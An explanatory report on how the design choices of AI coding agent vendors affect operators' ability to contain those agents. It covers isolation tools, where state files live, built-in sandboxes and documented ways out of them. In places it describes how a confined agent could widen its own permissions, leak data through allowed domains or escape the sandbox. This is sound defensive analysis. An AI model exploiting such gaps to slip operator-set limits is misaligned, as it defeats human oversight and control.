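# How the design of AI agents limits outside efforts to contain them

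## How an AI agent runs on a computer, and who can confine it

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out on a computer. Many agents run on machines that their developers do not own, such as a programmer's laptop or a company's servers. An agent's *vendor* is the company or project that develops and ships it, and its *operator* is the organisation or person that runs it on machines they control.

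An operator who does not want to rely on the agent behaving well can use *containment*, which means setting limits outside the model on what the agent can reach. A company might let an agent edit one project folder and connect to two servers, and block everything else. Whether this works depends partly on the operator's skill, and also on decisions the vendor made long before about where the agent keeps its files, which protections it starts on its own and who can turn them off. Products differ in how readily they run inside limits that an outsider has set, a property called *containability*.

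### From a request to a process on the machine

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a language model that selects actions, tools that execute them, and a control loop that keeps the model and tools running until the task is done. The tools and the loop are ordinary software. Together they form the *agent program*, which vendors often call the harness. Anthropic's glossary, for example, describes its coding agent Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

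Suppose a programmer opens a terminal (a window for typing commands) in a project folder, starts an agent and types "run the tests". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the current folder and the programmer's request. It sends the prompt to the model, normally over the network to the vendor's servers. The model returns either a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured piece of text that names a tool (here, the shell, which runs typed commands) and gives the command and the folder to run it in.

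At this point nothing has happened on the programmer's machine. The agent program reads the tool call and starts the command as a new process (a running program). The test runner loads the project's code, may start more processes, and prints its results. The agent program adds that output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. One request can take hundreds of calls.

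The model never acts on the computer directly. The agent program, or a process it started, carries out every action, and these processes have all the user's rights unless someone restricts them. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

Some actions don't involve a command. Claude Code reads and edits files within its own process. Agents also use MCP servers, which are separate programs that supply extra tools through a shared protocol, and hooks, which are commands the user has set to run automatically at fixed points in a session. A boundary around the test runner doesn't confine any of these.

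When the model runs elsewhere, the agent's connection to it has to stay open. This connection carries the files the agent reads, and Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that prompts and file contents go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox. The vendor's design affects where this data can go. According to Bolin, Codex lets its operator choose the address it sends prompts to, so an operator can point it at any server that supports the same interface.

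### Who can set limits

The vendor sets the first limits in code, by deciding which tools exist, what the agent program may do without asking, and whether a sandbox (a confined environment for running programs) starts by default. Vendors also write limits into the prompt. Codex, for instance, gives the model a description of its sandbox and instructions on when to ask for permission. Such text is a weak control because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, security guidance in a prompt works only through the model, and later text in the same prompt can override it.

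The user controls an agent by approving or refusing its actions. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent program stops before each file edit or shell command and waits for a yes. Anthropic found in its usage data that people approved roughly 93% of these prompts, and its engineers concluded that users pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows. The percentage alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless, but it does suggest that approval rarely stops an action. Newer modes give part of the job to a classifier, a second model that reviews actions and blocks risky ones. In both cases, approval determines whether an action runs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* also treats approval as separate from the sandbox, which sets technical boundaries. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing them.

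Operators can confine an agent in two ways. The first is to use the product's *managed settings*, which an organisation's administrator imposes and users cannot override. These settings work only as far as the vendor's code reads and applies them. The second is to set limits outside the product, using the operating system, the firewall or a virtual machine. Norway's labour and welfare agency did this with cplt, a tool it publishes that runs other vendors' agents, including GitHub Copilot CLI and Gemini CLI, within limits that the operating system enforces. On a personal laptop the user is also the operator, so nobody else checks what that person approves when the agent asks for permission.

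A regulator has no direct control over the machine. It acts mostly by imposing duties on the other parties, such as requiring a vendor to build or document a control, or an operator to use one. What these duties can achieve depends on what the product allows. For example, a hospital ordered to keep an agent away from patient records can comply and still use the agent only if the agent can run without access to those records.

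### The isolation tools

Tools for confining a program differ mainly in whether the program still sends requests directly to the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Programs use these requests, known as system calls, to open files, make connections and start other programs. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts the available sandboxes by this difference. Seatbelt, Landlock, bubblewrap and Linux containers leave the program using the host's kernel, while virtual machines give it a separate one.

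**Seatbelt** is the mechanism that Apple ships with macOS. Whoever starts a program supplies a profile, a list of rules about files and other resources, and the kernel applies it. The profile can deny everything by default and then allow particular folders. Vendors usually reach Seatbelt through a command named sandbox-exec. According to OpenParallax's *macOS*, Apple has deprecated this command, but it still works. Developers at Gas Town, another agent project, expect the underlying mechanism to survive because Apple's own services depend on it. That is a reasonable guess, but much of the agent security on the Mac still depends on the deprecated command.

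Linux has no single equivalent, so sandbox developers combine several parts. One of these, **Landlock**, lets any process give up access to files and network ports without an administrator's help. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains that processes inherit these limits from the process that started them and that nothing can lift the limits afterwards. Policies also stack, and a file opens only if every layer allows it, so an operator's policy and a vendor's policy can apply together without conflict. Because the network rules work by port number, they cannot on their own enforce a *network allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations with all others refused.

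**Seccomp** lets a program install a filter, and the kernel checks the number and arguments of each system call against it. The filter cannot follow a reference into the program's memory, so it can block the call that opens files but cannot check which file the call would open. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for sandbox developers.

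**User namespaces** let ordinary users build a private view of the file system, which normally takes administrator's powers. Inside a user namespace, a process has full powers over the resources that belong to that namespace, but none outside it. According to Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, ordinary users have been able to create these namespaces since version 3.8 of the kernel, and the namespaces can be nested up to 32 levels deep. **Bubblewrap**, a small tool that relies on this feature, starts from an empty file system and adds only the folders that the caller lists. According to its manual page, Arch Linux's *bwrap*, it needs a user namespace unless an administrator runs it. Some Linux systems restrict user namespaces, and a sandbox that depends on them may not start there.

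When a protection is unavailable, a program can continue without it (*fail open*) or refuse to run (*fail closed*). The sample code in Salaün's guide uses whatever Landlock features the running kernel supports and continues without Landlock if there are none, whereas bubblewrap by default exits with an error when it cannot complete its setup. An agent's vendor must likewise choose whether the agent runs when its sandbox is unavailable.

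**Containers**, of which Docker's are the best known, use namespaces and related kernel features to give a program its own files, process list and network connections. They are usually packaged as images that run the same way on many machines. Containers share the host's kernel. On a Mac, however, Docker runs its Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so they share the virtual machine's kernel. People who can use container tools usually have to be trusted as administrators, because Bubblewrap's developers warn that a user with access to tools like Docker can easily turn it into full control of the host.

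**gVisor** is a middle option between containers and virtual machines. It acts as a kernel for the confined program, intercepting the program's system calls, handling them in its own code, and making only a limited set of calls to the host. The gVisor project says of its own product that an attacker would have to break both gVisor and the host's kernel to escape. Compatibility is limited because a program cannot use any kernel feature that gVisor's developers have not reimplemented.

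A **virtual machine** runs a complete second operating system, including its own kernel, on simulated hardware. The same gVisor guide calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation but criticizes their memory use and start-up time. **MicroVMs** reduce both by leaving out devices and functions that a short-lived task does not need. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services developed for its own cloud, is the usual example.

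Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less well than microVMs, but says the comparison between Seatbelt and a microVM depends on which attacks the operator has in mind. A separate kernel also does not help with openings that the operator makes on purpose. In any of these environments, an agent with network access can leak the data it can read, and an agent with write access to a project can damage that project. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that file limits and network limits each fail without the other, because an agent with unrestricted network access can send out secret keys, and an agent with unrestricted file access can escape the sandbox and regain network access.

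### What the boundary goes around

The same tool can enclose different parts of an agent system. A *per-command sandbox* places an operating-system boundary around the commands the agent runs, but not around the agent program itself. A *whole-process boundary* encloses the agent program and everything it starts. When Claude Code uses its built-in sandbox, the test runner is inside, while the file-editing tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the host. When the operator starts Claude Code in a container, all of them are inside. Codex's built-in sandbox has a similar boundary. Bolin explains that it applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that MCP servers have to supply their own protections.

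The agent program needs login credentials, a connection to the model and a place to store its settings. The test runner needs none of these, so a sandbox that confines only the commands and leaves the agent program outside can have much tighter rules. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, recommends a version of this arrangement under the name "external sandbox", in which the agent's code runs in a dedicated sandbox and the agent itself runs elsewhere. But containment then depends on the agent program, which constantly reads untrusted text and determines what goes into the sandbox. Anthropic considers its own per-command sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work and directs users to a whole-process boundary instead.

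The agent program creates the sandbox for each command, because it is the part that can tell a command from its own internal work. An operator working from outside sees one program and its descendants, and in practice has to confine them all together rather than command by command. The operator must then allow whatever access the vendor designed the agent program to need. To run Claude Code inside Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, for example, an operator has to allow writing to the project, to a temporary folder and to Claude Code's configuration files in the *home directory* (the folder that holds a user's personal files and program settings). The operator also has to allow connections to the model's provider and, for some kinds of login, to two further addresses.

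Operators can also combine the two by running a per-command sandbox inside a container. This *nested sandbox* often has problems because the container may block kernel features that the sandbox needs.

### The question, and where the evidence comes from

A vendor's design choices can make an outside boundary harder to set up, less protective or impossible. The extra work can be quite small. On Linux and macOS, for example, Claude Code will not start under the administrator account when the user has switched permission prompts off. This is a sensible precaution, but anyone who builds a container for unattended runs must therefore set up an ordinary user account inside it. A boundary is less protective when the agent program cannot work without access to something the operator wanted to protect. It is impossible when the agent program requires something the boundary rules out, such as starting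 its own sandbox where the kernel does not permit one.

Most of the public evidence on how agents run and can be confined comes from coding agents. They run directly in a developer's terminal, next to the developer's keys and source code, so the problem of confining them came up early. Much of their code is also public. The newsletter writer rickhigh lists Codex, SpaceXAI's Grok Build and DeepSeek Harness among the agent programs with code on GitHub, and Bolin refers readers to Codex's public issues and proposed code changes for the reasoning behind its design. These records are useful because official descriptions are often thin. Willison complains that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

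Coding agents may not be typical. Pirch and colleagues exclude them from their study because their environment, tools and privileges are more tightly controlled. They study assistants like OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles email, calendars and other accounts and can install new skills for itself. If they are right, coding agents are easier to confine, and the record understates how hard it is to confine other agents. But their description fits a coding assistant on a vendor's servers better than one that runs in a terminal with all of its user's rights. Prasakis, who built a sandbox for terminal agents, treats the agent as the adversary from the start.

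## Vendor documentation: state files and the home directory

Between sessions, an agent program keeps the user's settings and login, past conversations, approvals the user has given, and any add-ons. These *state files* are usually in the home directory, in a folder the vendor chose. An operator who encloses the whole agent program has to decide what access it gets to that folder. Vendors' documentation of the locations is good evidence of the intended layout, but only bug reports can show where the code departs from it.

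### Where each agent keeps its files

In the paths below, `~` stands for the home directory, and a dot at the start of a name hides the file or folder from ordinary listings.

Claude Code's main folder is `~/.claude`. According to Anthropic, it holds settings, plugins, login credentials, prompt history, caches, logs and *transcripts*, which are records of each session. The program itself writes a separate file, `~/.claude.json`, next to the folder. Anthropic says this file contains account details, MCP server configurations, some global preferences, and a record of which projects the user trusts. Temporary files go to the system's temporary folder.

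According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex keeps a settings file, a history file, logs, caches and the user's hooks in `~/.codex`. It stores login credentials either in a file there or in the operating system's keychain, a protected store for passwords.

GitHub's Copilot CLI keeps its files in `~/.copilot`, and GitHub documents sixteen top-level items in that directory. One of them, `permissions-config.json`, records which tools and folders the user has approved for each project. The command-line version of Cursor, another coding agent, has a settings file at `~/.cursor/cli-config.json`. Cursor's *Configuration* shows that this file contains the lists of allowed and forbidden operations, the approval mode and the sandbox mode.

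OpenCode, an agent that works with models from several companies, stores its files in three folders. OpenCode's *Config* lists `~/.config/opencode` as the location of the user's settings. OpenCode's *Troubleshooting* lists `~/.local/share/opencode` for the database and logs, and `~/.local/state/opencode` for the background server's small registration file.

| Agent | Default location | What it stores there | Does one setting move all of it? |
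| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | `~/.claude` and `~/.claude.json` | Settings, credentials, transcripts, history, plugins; in the separate file, account details, MCP servers and trust decisions | `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` moves both; temporary files have their own setting |
| Codex | `~/.codex` | Settings, hooks, history, logs, caches, and credentials unless they are in the keychain | Yes, `CODEX_HOME` |
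| Copilot CLI | `~/.copilot` | Settings, saved permissions, hooks, plugins, session history, logs | `COPILOT_HOME` moves everything except the cache |
| Cursor CLI | `~/.cursor/cli-config.json` | Permissions, approval mode, sandbox mode | `CURSOR_CONFIG_DIR` moves this file |
| OpenCode | `~/.config/opencode`, `~/.local/share/opencode`, `~/.local/state/opencode` | Settings in the first; credentials, database and logs in the second; server registration in the third | No, each part moves separately |

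Gemini CLI also keeps user settings in the home directory. Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* lists the user file as `~/.gemini/settings.json` and gives administrators separate system-wide files, which on Linux are in `/etc/gemini-cli`. Gemini CLI stopped serving consumer accounts on 18 June 2026, and Google directs those users to its Antigravity products, according to its *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Organisations with Standard or Enterprise licences and holders of paid API keys keep access, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). The remaining users therefore include many of the operators most likely to want an outside boundary.

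### Why the location matters to an outside boundary

Sandboxes identify files by their paths. An operator can let a program read one folder and write to another, but the operating system does not distinguish a file that holds a colour theme from one that holds a password. When a vendor puts both in one folder, the simplest rule allows or blocks access to both. Operators can write rules for individual files if they know what each file does and how the program behaves when it cannot open one.

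Even read access to `~/.claude` is a problem. Anthropic warns that Claude Code writes anything that passes through a tool into a transcript, including file contents, command output and pasted text. The transcripts are plain text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions, and one folder tree holds them for all of a user's projects. If an operator limits an agent to one project but grants it `~/.claude` so that it can run, the agent program can also read the transcripts from every other project, including any password that a command printed. Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days by default. Operators can reduce the exposure by shortening that period to one day or by turning off transcripts entirely.

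Write access is a separate problem because agent programs save users' choices. When a Copilot CLI user approves a tool, the program records the decision in `permissions-config.json` so it doesn't have to ask again. Cursor's command-line agent overwrites some fields of its settings file, fills in missing ones and recreates the file if it becomes corrupted. Claude Code saves changes from its settings menu mostly in `~/.claude/settings.json`. Each program therefore writes to files that also determine what it may do in the next session. Most operators would prefer that an agent be able to read its permissions but not edit them. Making the files read-only achieves this, but the program can then no longer save the user's approvals and preferences.

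A single file can also mix user settings with the program's own records. Claude Code has to update `~/.claude.json` with its own bookkeeping, but the same file lists MCP servers and trusted projects, so a path rule that blocks writes to those lists also blocks the bookkeeping. GitHub has partly solved this in Copilot CLI. Earlier versions kept both kinds of content in `config.json`, while current versions keep the settings in `settings.json` and move old ones there automatically. An operator could in principle make `settings.json` read-only and leave `config.json` writable, although `config.json` still holds the records of installed plugins.

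Claude Code also writes to some files outside the vendor's folder, `~/.claude`. When a user gives a command standing approval, the program saves the approval in the project, in `.claude/settings.local.json`. According to Anthropic, if the user started the program in a subfolder of a Git repository (a project whose history the tool Git tracks), the file usually goes at the top of the repository instead. The program may also add a line to the user's global Git ignore file, normally elsewhere in the home directory, so that nobody shares the approvals by accident. These writes are meant to help the user, but an operator who granted access only to the subfolder and `~/.claude` has not allowed for either of them.

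### Anthropic's minimum list for Claude Code

Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a beta research preview, wraps an entire process in Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Anthropic publishes instructions for running all of Claude Code inside it, which in effect list the minimum access the program needs.

The runtime starts out strict. It refuses all network connections and permits writing only to a few paths of its own. The operator then lists exceptions in a settings file. Claude Code needs to write to:

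- the project folder
- `~/.claude` and `~/.claude.json`
- the temporary folder, which is `/tmp` on Linux and `/private/tmp` on macOS

It needs to connect to:

- `api.anthropic.com`, or the address of another company that supplies the model
- `claude.ai` and `platform.claude.com`, if the user signs in with an account (runs that use an API key can leave these out)

On a Mac, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, and Seatbelt checks the real location, so a rule granting access has to name `/private/tmp`. Other programs also use the temporary folder, so an operator who wants to grant less access can set `CLAUDE_CODE_TMPDIR` to give Claude Code its own.

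Claude Code's web-fetching tool contacts `api.anthropic.com` by default to check whether a site is safe, even when a company gets its model from a provider other than Anthropic. Anthropic therefore tells such companies to keep the address on the network list unless they turn the check off.

On Linux, the runtime applies a write permission only to a path that already exists. Neither `~/.claude` nor `~/.claude.json` exists on a fresh machine, so the operator must create the folder and a `.claude.json` file containing `{}` before the first launch. Otherwise, the write permissions would have no effect, even though the settings would look correct.

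After that, one short command starts Claude Code inside the boundary. The runtime refuses to start if its settings file is invalid. If the default settings file is missing, the runtime starts with its strict defaults, and Anthropic cautions operators that a clean start doesn't prove their settings loaded. Both mistakes leave the agent with less access than the operator intended, which is safer than leaving it with more.

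Anthropic warns that a confined session with write access to configuration files can affect later sessions that run without the sandbox, and it advises operators to deny writes to those paths. This advice is workable because the runtime automatically blocks the riskiest files in the project and a denial always overrides a grant, but it is awkward to follow. The operator must first open `~/.claude`, because the program needs it, and then close parts of it again. The guide does not list those parts, so the operator must identify them from the folder's documentation. Anthropic also recommends reviewing the writable paths after any unattended run.

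The example is fair evidence that Claude Code can run inside a whole-process boundary. The list is short, and an administrator could apply it by hand. The example is weaker evidence about boundaries that outsiders build, because Anthropic makes both the agent and the sandbox and knows what the agent needs. Outsiders depend on Anthropic to keep publishing the list and to keep it accurate.

Docker leaves the user's `~/.claude` folder out of its sandboxes instead of sorting through it. Docker's *Claude Code* explains that only the project's own configuration is available inside. When a user signs in with a Claude subscription, a proxy (a go-between for network traffic) handles the login, so the sandbox never stores the credentials. This removes most of the difficulty, but users lose their personal settings inside the sandbox. Docker's list of common questions has an entry on this with workarounds,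 so a fair number of users seem to notice.

OpenAI's example container for Codex instead keeps Codex's configuration in storage that survives a restart. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in such a container with its own sandbox off, a malicious project can send out anything available in the container, including Codex's credentials. Docker's proxy reduces this risk by keeping the login outside the sandbox.

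### The XDG specification

Linux developers already have a convention for separating these files. Bastian, Karlitskaya and colleagues (2021), in *XDG Base Directory Specification*, define a base folder for each kind of file that a program keeps for a user:

- configuration, in `~/.config`
- data, in `~/.local/share`
- state, in `~/.local/state`
- cache, in `~/.cache`

Programs normally make their own subfolder in each base folder. *State* has a narrower meaning here than in "state files". It covers things that should survive a restart but are not important or portable enough to count as data, such as logs, command history and lists of recently used files. A cache holds non-essential files. The user can move each base folder by setting its *environment variable*, a named value that a program can read when it starts. `XDG_CONFIG_HOME`, for example, moves the configuration folder.

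The specification defines where programs should look for files. It is not about security, but its division of files would help an operator set a boundary that lets an agent program read its configuration, write its state and cache, and do nothing else in the home directory. Bastian and colleagues also ask programs to be ready for a write to fail and to skip a file they cannot read. This may matter more for containment than the folder names, because an agent program that carries on after a refused write is much easier to confine than one that crashes.

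The specification, however, has no separate category for credentials. It also does not forbid a program from rewriting its own configuration, so an agent could comply fully and still expect write access to the files that hold its permissions.

Of the agents described here, OpenCode follows the specification most closely. An operator can make its settings read-only and leave its database and logs writable without handling files individually. But according to its documentation, `auth.json`, which holds API keys and login tokens, is in the same folder as the database and logs, so separating credentials from history still requires a rule for that file. OpenCode also uses a background server to manage sessions, plugins and permissions, so an operator has to put both the server and the window the user types into inside the boundary.

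The other products follow the specification in part or hardly at all. Copilot CLI uses the standard location for its cache, which on Linux is `~/.cache/copilot`, and keeps everything else in one place. Cursor's command-line agent uses `XDG_CONFIG_HOME` on Linux if it is set, but defaults to `~/.cursor`. Claude Code and Codex each default to their own folder, which holds all four kinds of file.

Third parties have tried to compensate. Nix builds a computer's software setup from written declarations, and MyNixOS's *programs.claude-code.configDir* documents an option that can place Claude Code's folder at `~/.config/claude` by setting `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR`. MyNixOS's *programs.github-copilot-cli.configDir* describes the same approach for Copilot CLI, using `COPILOT_HOME`. The result is tidier but no easier to confine, because Claude Code's transcripts and plugins move along with the settings,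 so the configuration folder now contains data, state and caches too. Only the vendor can separate them, because its code decides where each file goes.

### The case for one folder, and what relocation can do

Vendors have good reasons to keep an agent's files in one folder in the home directory. Users have one place to look when they want to back up, inspect or delete the files, and command-line tools have put hidden folders in the home directory for decades. GitHub can list in a single table which items in `~/.copilot` are safe to delete and what the user loses with each. A single folder also helps some operators. They need one rule to cover Codex's files but at least three to cover OpenCode's, and the extra rules have no benefit if they are content to let the agent program use all of its own files.

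Relocation settings also answer much of the objection. An operator can point `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR`, `CODEX_HOME` or `COPILOT_HOME` at a new folder and use it only for confined runs. The boundary can then block access to the user's ordinary settings, history and credentials. Unconfined sessions read the ordinary folder, so they do not pick up what the confined agent wrote in the new one, although both kinds of session still share any settings saved in the project. With Claude Code, the setting also moves `.claude.json` into the new folder, so the operator needs to grant access to one location instead of two. Anthropic's *Environment variables* suggests the setting for a similar purpose, running two accounts side by side.

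Both vendors limit who can use these settings. An administrator can impose `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` through managed settings, but Claude Code ignores it in a project's settings, so a downloaded project cannot redirect the folder. OpenAI similarly stops project files from redirecting Codex's credentials or changing how it logs in. These limits defend against hostile projects and show that both companies regard some of this configuration as a security matter.

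Moving the folder cannot separate the files kept in it. The agent program still needs its login in the new folder and still writes to its own settings there. Codex offers slightly more control, since OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists separate settings for the folder that holds its logs and the one that holds its database of resumable work. Copilot CLI also has a setting for moving its separate cache.

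Storing credentials in a keychain keeps them out of the folder, but the boundary must then let the program reach the keychain, and containers often don't have one. GitHub's documentation is unclear about what Copilot CLI does when there is no keychain. GitHub's *Command-line commands* says the program stores the login token in a plain-text file under `~/.copilot` if it finds no credential store, but GitHub's guide to the folder lists plain-text storage as an option that is off by default. Operators who need to know where the token is stored will have to test it.

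Layouts also change from one release to the next. Before version 2.1.211, Claude Code kept a project's local settings in the folder where the user started it. Now it usually keeps them at the top of the repository. Copilot CLI moved users from one settings file to two automatically, at startup. Such changes can go unnoticed by most users because the new version looks in the right place. But an operator's rules name exact paths, so an update can break a working boundary or leave a rule guarding a file that the program no longer uses.

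## Vendor documentation: what built-in sandboxes cover and who can switch them off

Operators who don't want to maintain their own list of paths can use the agent's built-in sandbox. Claude Code and Codex both have a per-command sandbox, and each vendor decides whether its sandbox starts, what it doesn't cover and who may turn it off.

Vendors revise their documentation often, so claims based on it need dates. Anthropic's sandbox guide describes Claude Code as of 21 October 2026. OpenAI's main pages on Codex date from 26 May 2026, and some details may have changed since. GitHub's announcements from June to October 2026 cover Copilot, mainly what administrators can control.

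| | Claude Code, October 2026 | Codex, May 2026 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| On by default? | No | Yes |
| What does it enclose? | Shell commands and the processes they start | Commands that Codex starts, with limits on its file operations too |
| Where can commands write? | The project, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | The project and temporary folders, except some protected subfolders |
| What can they connect to? | Nothing until someone approves a destination | Nothing until someone turns the network on |
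| Does it work on native Windows? | No | Yes |
| What if it cannot start? | Commands run without it | Codex shows a warning |

### Defaults and coverage

A Claude Code user turns the sandbox on by typing `/sandbox` in a session or by changing a settings file. In Codex, according to OpenAI, the sandbox applies automatically in the default mode, `workspace-write`, which lets Codex edit files in the project and run routine commands there. If the project folder is not under version control, Codex recommends a read-only mode, presumably because mistakes are harder to undo without version control.

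Anthropic does not explain in its guide why the sandbox is off by default, but its troubleshooting advice suggests that having it on from the start would break some people's work before they knew the sandbox existed. Docker commands do not work inside the sandbox, most database drivers cannot connect from it, and several common cloud tools may fail in it on a Mac.

Turning on the sandbox also makes Claude Code ask for approval less often. By default, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt because the operating system limits what they can do. Even in manual mode, a command that rewrites a project file can run without approval, although Claude Code's own editing tool would ask first. Users who want both protections can keep the prompts. OpenAI also presents its sandbox as a way to reduce approval fatigue.

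Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers, hooks and web tools all run outside the sandbox, as do small helpers such as the command that fills in the status line. A sandbox rule can therefore easily cover less than it seems to. A rule against reading a folder stops a shell command from printing the files in it, but does not stop Claude Code's Read tool from opening them. The sandbox's list of allowed domains has no effect on the tool that fetches web pages.

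The University of Vermont warns about this gap in its guidance on Claude Code and recommends a permission rule for any path the agent should never touch. Claude Code checks a rule that denies reading before running its own tools, and also adds the rule to the sandbox's configuration, so it applies to sandboxed commands too. The rule does not confine an MCP server, which can open any file the user can.

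Codex's sandbox covers somewhat more, since OpenAI says the limits apply to built-in file operations as well as to commands. MCP servers are again outside the sandbox. Codex always asks for approval before it calls an MCP tool labelled as destructive, but the tool's developer writes that label, so the check depends on the developer labelling the tool correctly.

### What a sandboxed command can read, write and connect to

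Both products restrict writing more than reading. In October 2026, a sandboxed command in Claude Code could by default read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic says so and leaves it to users to list the files they want to protect. Users can also turn on one setting that blocks reading in the home directory and other places that hold user files, except for the project and a few other locations.

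A more elaborate option lets a command use a credential without seeing it. Claude Code gives the command a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real key when the command sends a request to an approved server. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, which requires an additional, experimental setting. For keys stored in files, the swap works on Linux but not on macOS, where Claude Code blocks the file entirely. An operator can also hide only part of a file by giving Claude Code a pattern that matches the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the real file readable by default, so a small mistake in the pattern can expose the key. An operator can change this default so that Claude Code blocks the file instead.

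Both vendors block writes to some paths inside folders that are otherwise writable. In the project, Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to the agent's settings, hooks and list of MCP servers. It also blocks changes to most of `~/.claude` and all of `~/.claude.json`, so that a command can't widen its own permissions. No setting exempts individual paths from this protection, so the only way to lift it is to turn off all of the sandbox's file limits.

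An operator's whole-process boundary can't easily copy this arrangement, because it also encloses the agent program, which has to write to `~/.claude`.

Codex makes the project's `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders read-only, including everything under them. OpenAI notes that the last two are protected only if they already exist as folders. Git stores a project's history in `.git`, so saving a new version (a commit) presumably needs approval to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code blocks only the parts of `.git` that can make Git run other programs, so ordinary commits still work.

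Claude Code sends a sandboxed command's network traffic through a proxy whose list of allowed destinations starts empty. When a command needs a new destination, the user can allow it for the session or permanently. The proxy allows or blocks each connection based on the host name the command supplies, and by default it does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic therefore warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data leak out, and that code designed to get around the proxy may be able to reach hosts that are not on the list. Operators who need a stronger guarantee have to supply their own proxy that inspects the traffic.

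Codex's default is simpler and stricter, since commands have no network access. But if a user turns the network on, commands get unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a separate filter, which was off by default in May 2026. Web search has its own setting. By default, Codex searches an index of pages that OpenAI maintains, so text from the web can reach the model even when commands are offline. OpenAI advises users to treat that text as untrusted.

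### Native Windows and failed starts

On native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox. Anthropic directs Windows users who want one to WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows. Codex has its own Windows sandbox, but according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, a company's list of forbidden files on native Windows applies to Codex's direct file tools and not to commands run in the shell. Claude Code's sandbox has the opposite gap, since its rules apply to commands but not to the file tools.

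By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if a required package is missing or the platform does not support sandboxing. An operator can change this with the setting `failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code exit at startup instead. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code "shows a warning" before it continues without the sandbox. The October version of the sentence does not mention a warning. The program may no longer show one, or the text may just have been shortened.

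If a company turns on `failIfUnavailable` for everyone, Claude Code won't start on native Windows. For companies with a mix of machines, Anthropic suggests sending the setting only to Macs and Linux machines, or moving Windows users to WSL2 or a container.

Codex shows a warning at startup when it can't find bubblewrap or can't create the user namespace it needs. OpenAI does not say in its sandbox guide whether commands then fail or run unconfined.

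This problem arises on Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used version of Linux whose default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating user namespaces. Both vendors tell users to load a profile that makes an exception for bubblewrap alone. If that doesn't work, OpenAI offers a command that removes the restriction for the whole machine. Using it to confine one program would weaken a protection against every program on the computer.

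Copilot's desktop app appears to fail closed. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a post of 21 October 2026 by the consultancy Convective, says that the local sandbox GitHub released for the app on 23 September returns an error when it can't apply its limits, instead of running the command without them. The post also says that the sandbox doesn't cover cloud sessions or remote machines.

### Documented ways out of the sandbox

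Some ordinary tools cannot work inside these limits, so each vendor builds in exceptions and documents them openly. Operators need to know who approves these exceptions, because it may be a second model or nobody.

**Retrying without the sandbox.** When a sandboxed command fails in Claude Code, the model sees the error and may ask to run the command again unsandboxed. In October 2026, the outcome depended on the permission mode:

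- In manual mode, and in the mode that accepts file edits automatically, the user gets a prompt that marks the command as unsandboxed.
- In auto mode, a classifier decides.
- In the mode that never asks, Claude Code refuses.
- In the mode that bypasses permissions, the command runs with no prompt.

A standing approval in Claude Code can also apply outside the sandbox. If a user has allowed every command that begins with `curl`, a common download tool, Claude Code can retry such a command outside the sandbox without asking again. The user may have meant only to stop repeated prompts. Anthropic offers a separate rule that forces a prompt for every unsandboxed retry, and it overrides both the standing approval and the bypass mode.

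An administrator can set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, which makes Claude Code ignore the model's requests to run commands outside the sandbox. Commands that a developer types directly still usually run outside it. Anthropic points out that the developer could run the same commands in any other terminal.

By default, the user must approve any Codex command that needs more access than the sandbox allows. Users can hand this decision to a reviewer agent, which checks for risks such as data theft and destructive actions. The reviewer refuses critical-risk actions and approves high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids them. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run. Administrators can require or prohibit the use of this reviewer.

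On 26 October 2026, GitHub made "assisted permissions" generally available in Copilot CLI, the Copilot app and the editor Visual Studio Code (GitHub, 2026). A language model evaluates each request to run a command, open a path or visit a web address. Requests it classes as clearly safe go ahead, and the user decides the rest. With this release, all three vendors offered a mode in which a model can approve some actions that would otherwise wait for a person. Operators who rely on human approval as a check on the agent should find out which mode their users have chosen.

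**Excluding commands.** Claude Code users can also list commands that always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends this for tools like Docker that don't work inside it, but advises users to try a narrower exception first, such as making one more folder writable. An excluded command has the user's full access to files and the network. It still goes through the normal permission checks, but in bypass mode it usually runs without asking the user for approval.

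Excluding a tool from the sandbox is most dangerous when the tool takes instructions from a file in the project. Anthropic warns that Claude could write that file and then run it outside the sandbox. Claude Code limits the risk somewhat by matching exclusions against the whole command line, so a line that chains an excluded command to an ordinary one stays entirely sandboxed.

Codex has a similar feature, which OpenAI calls rules. A rule can allow commands that begin a certain way to run outside the sandbox, forbid them from doing so, or require a prompt first.

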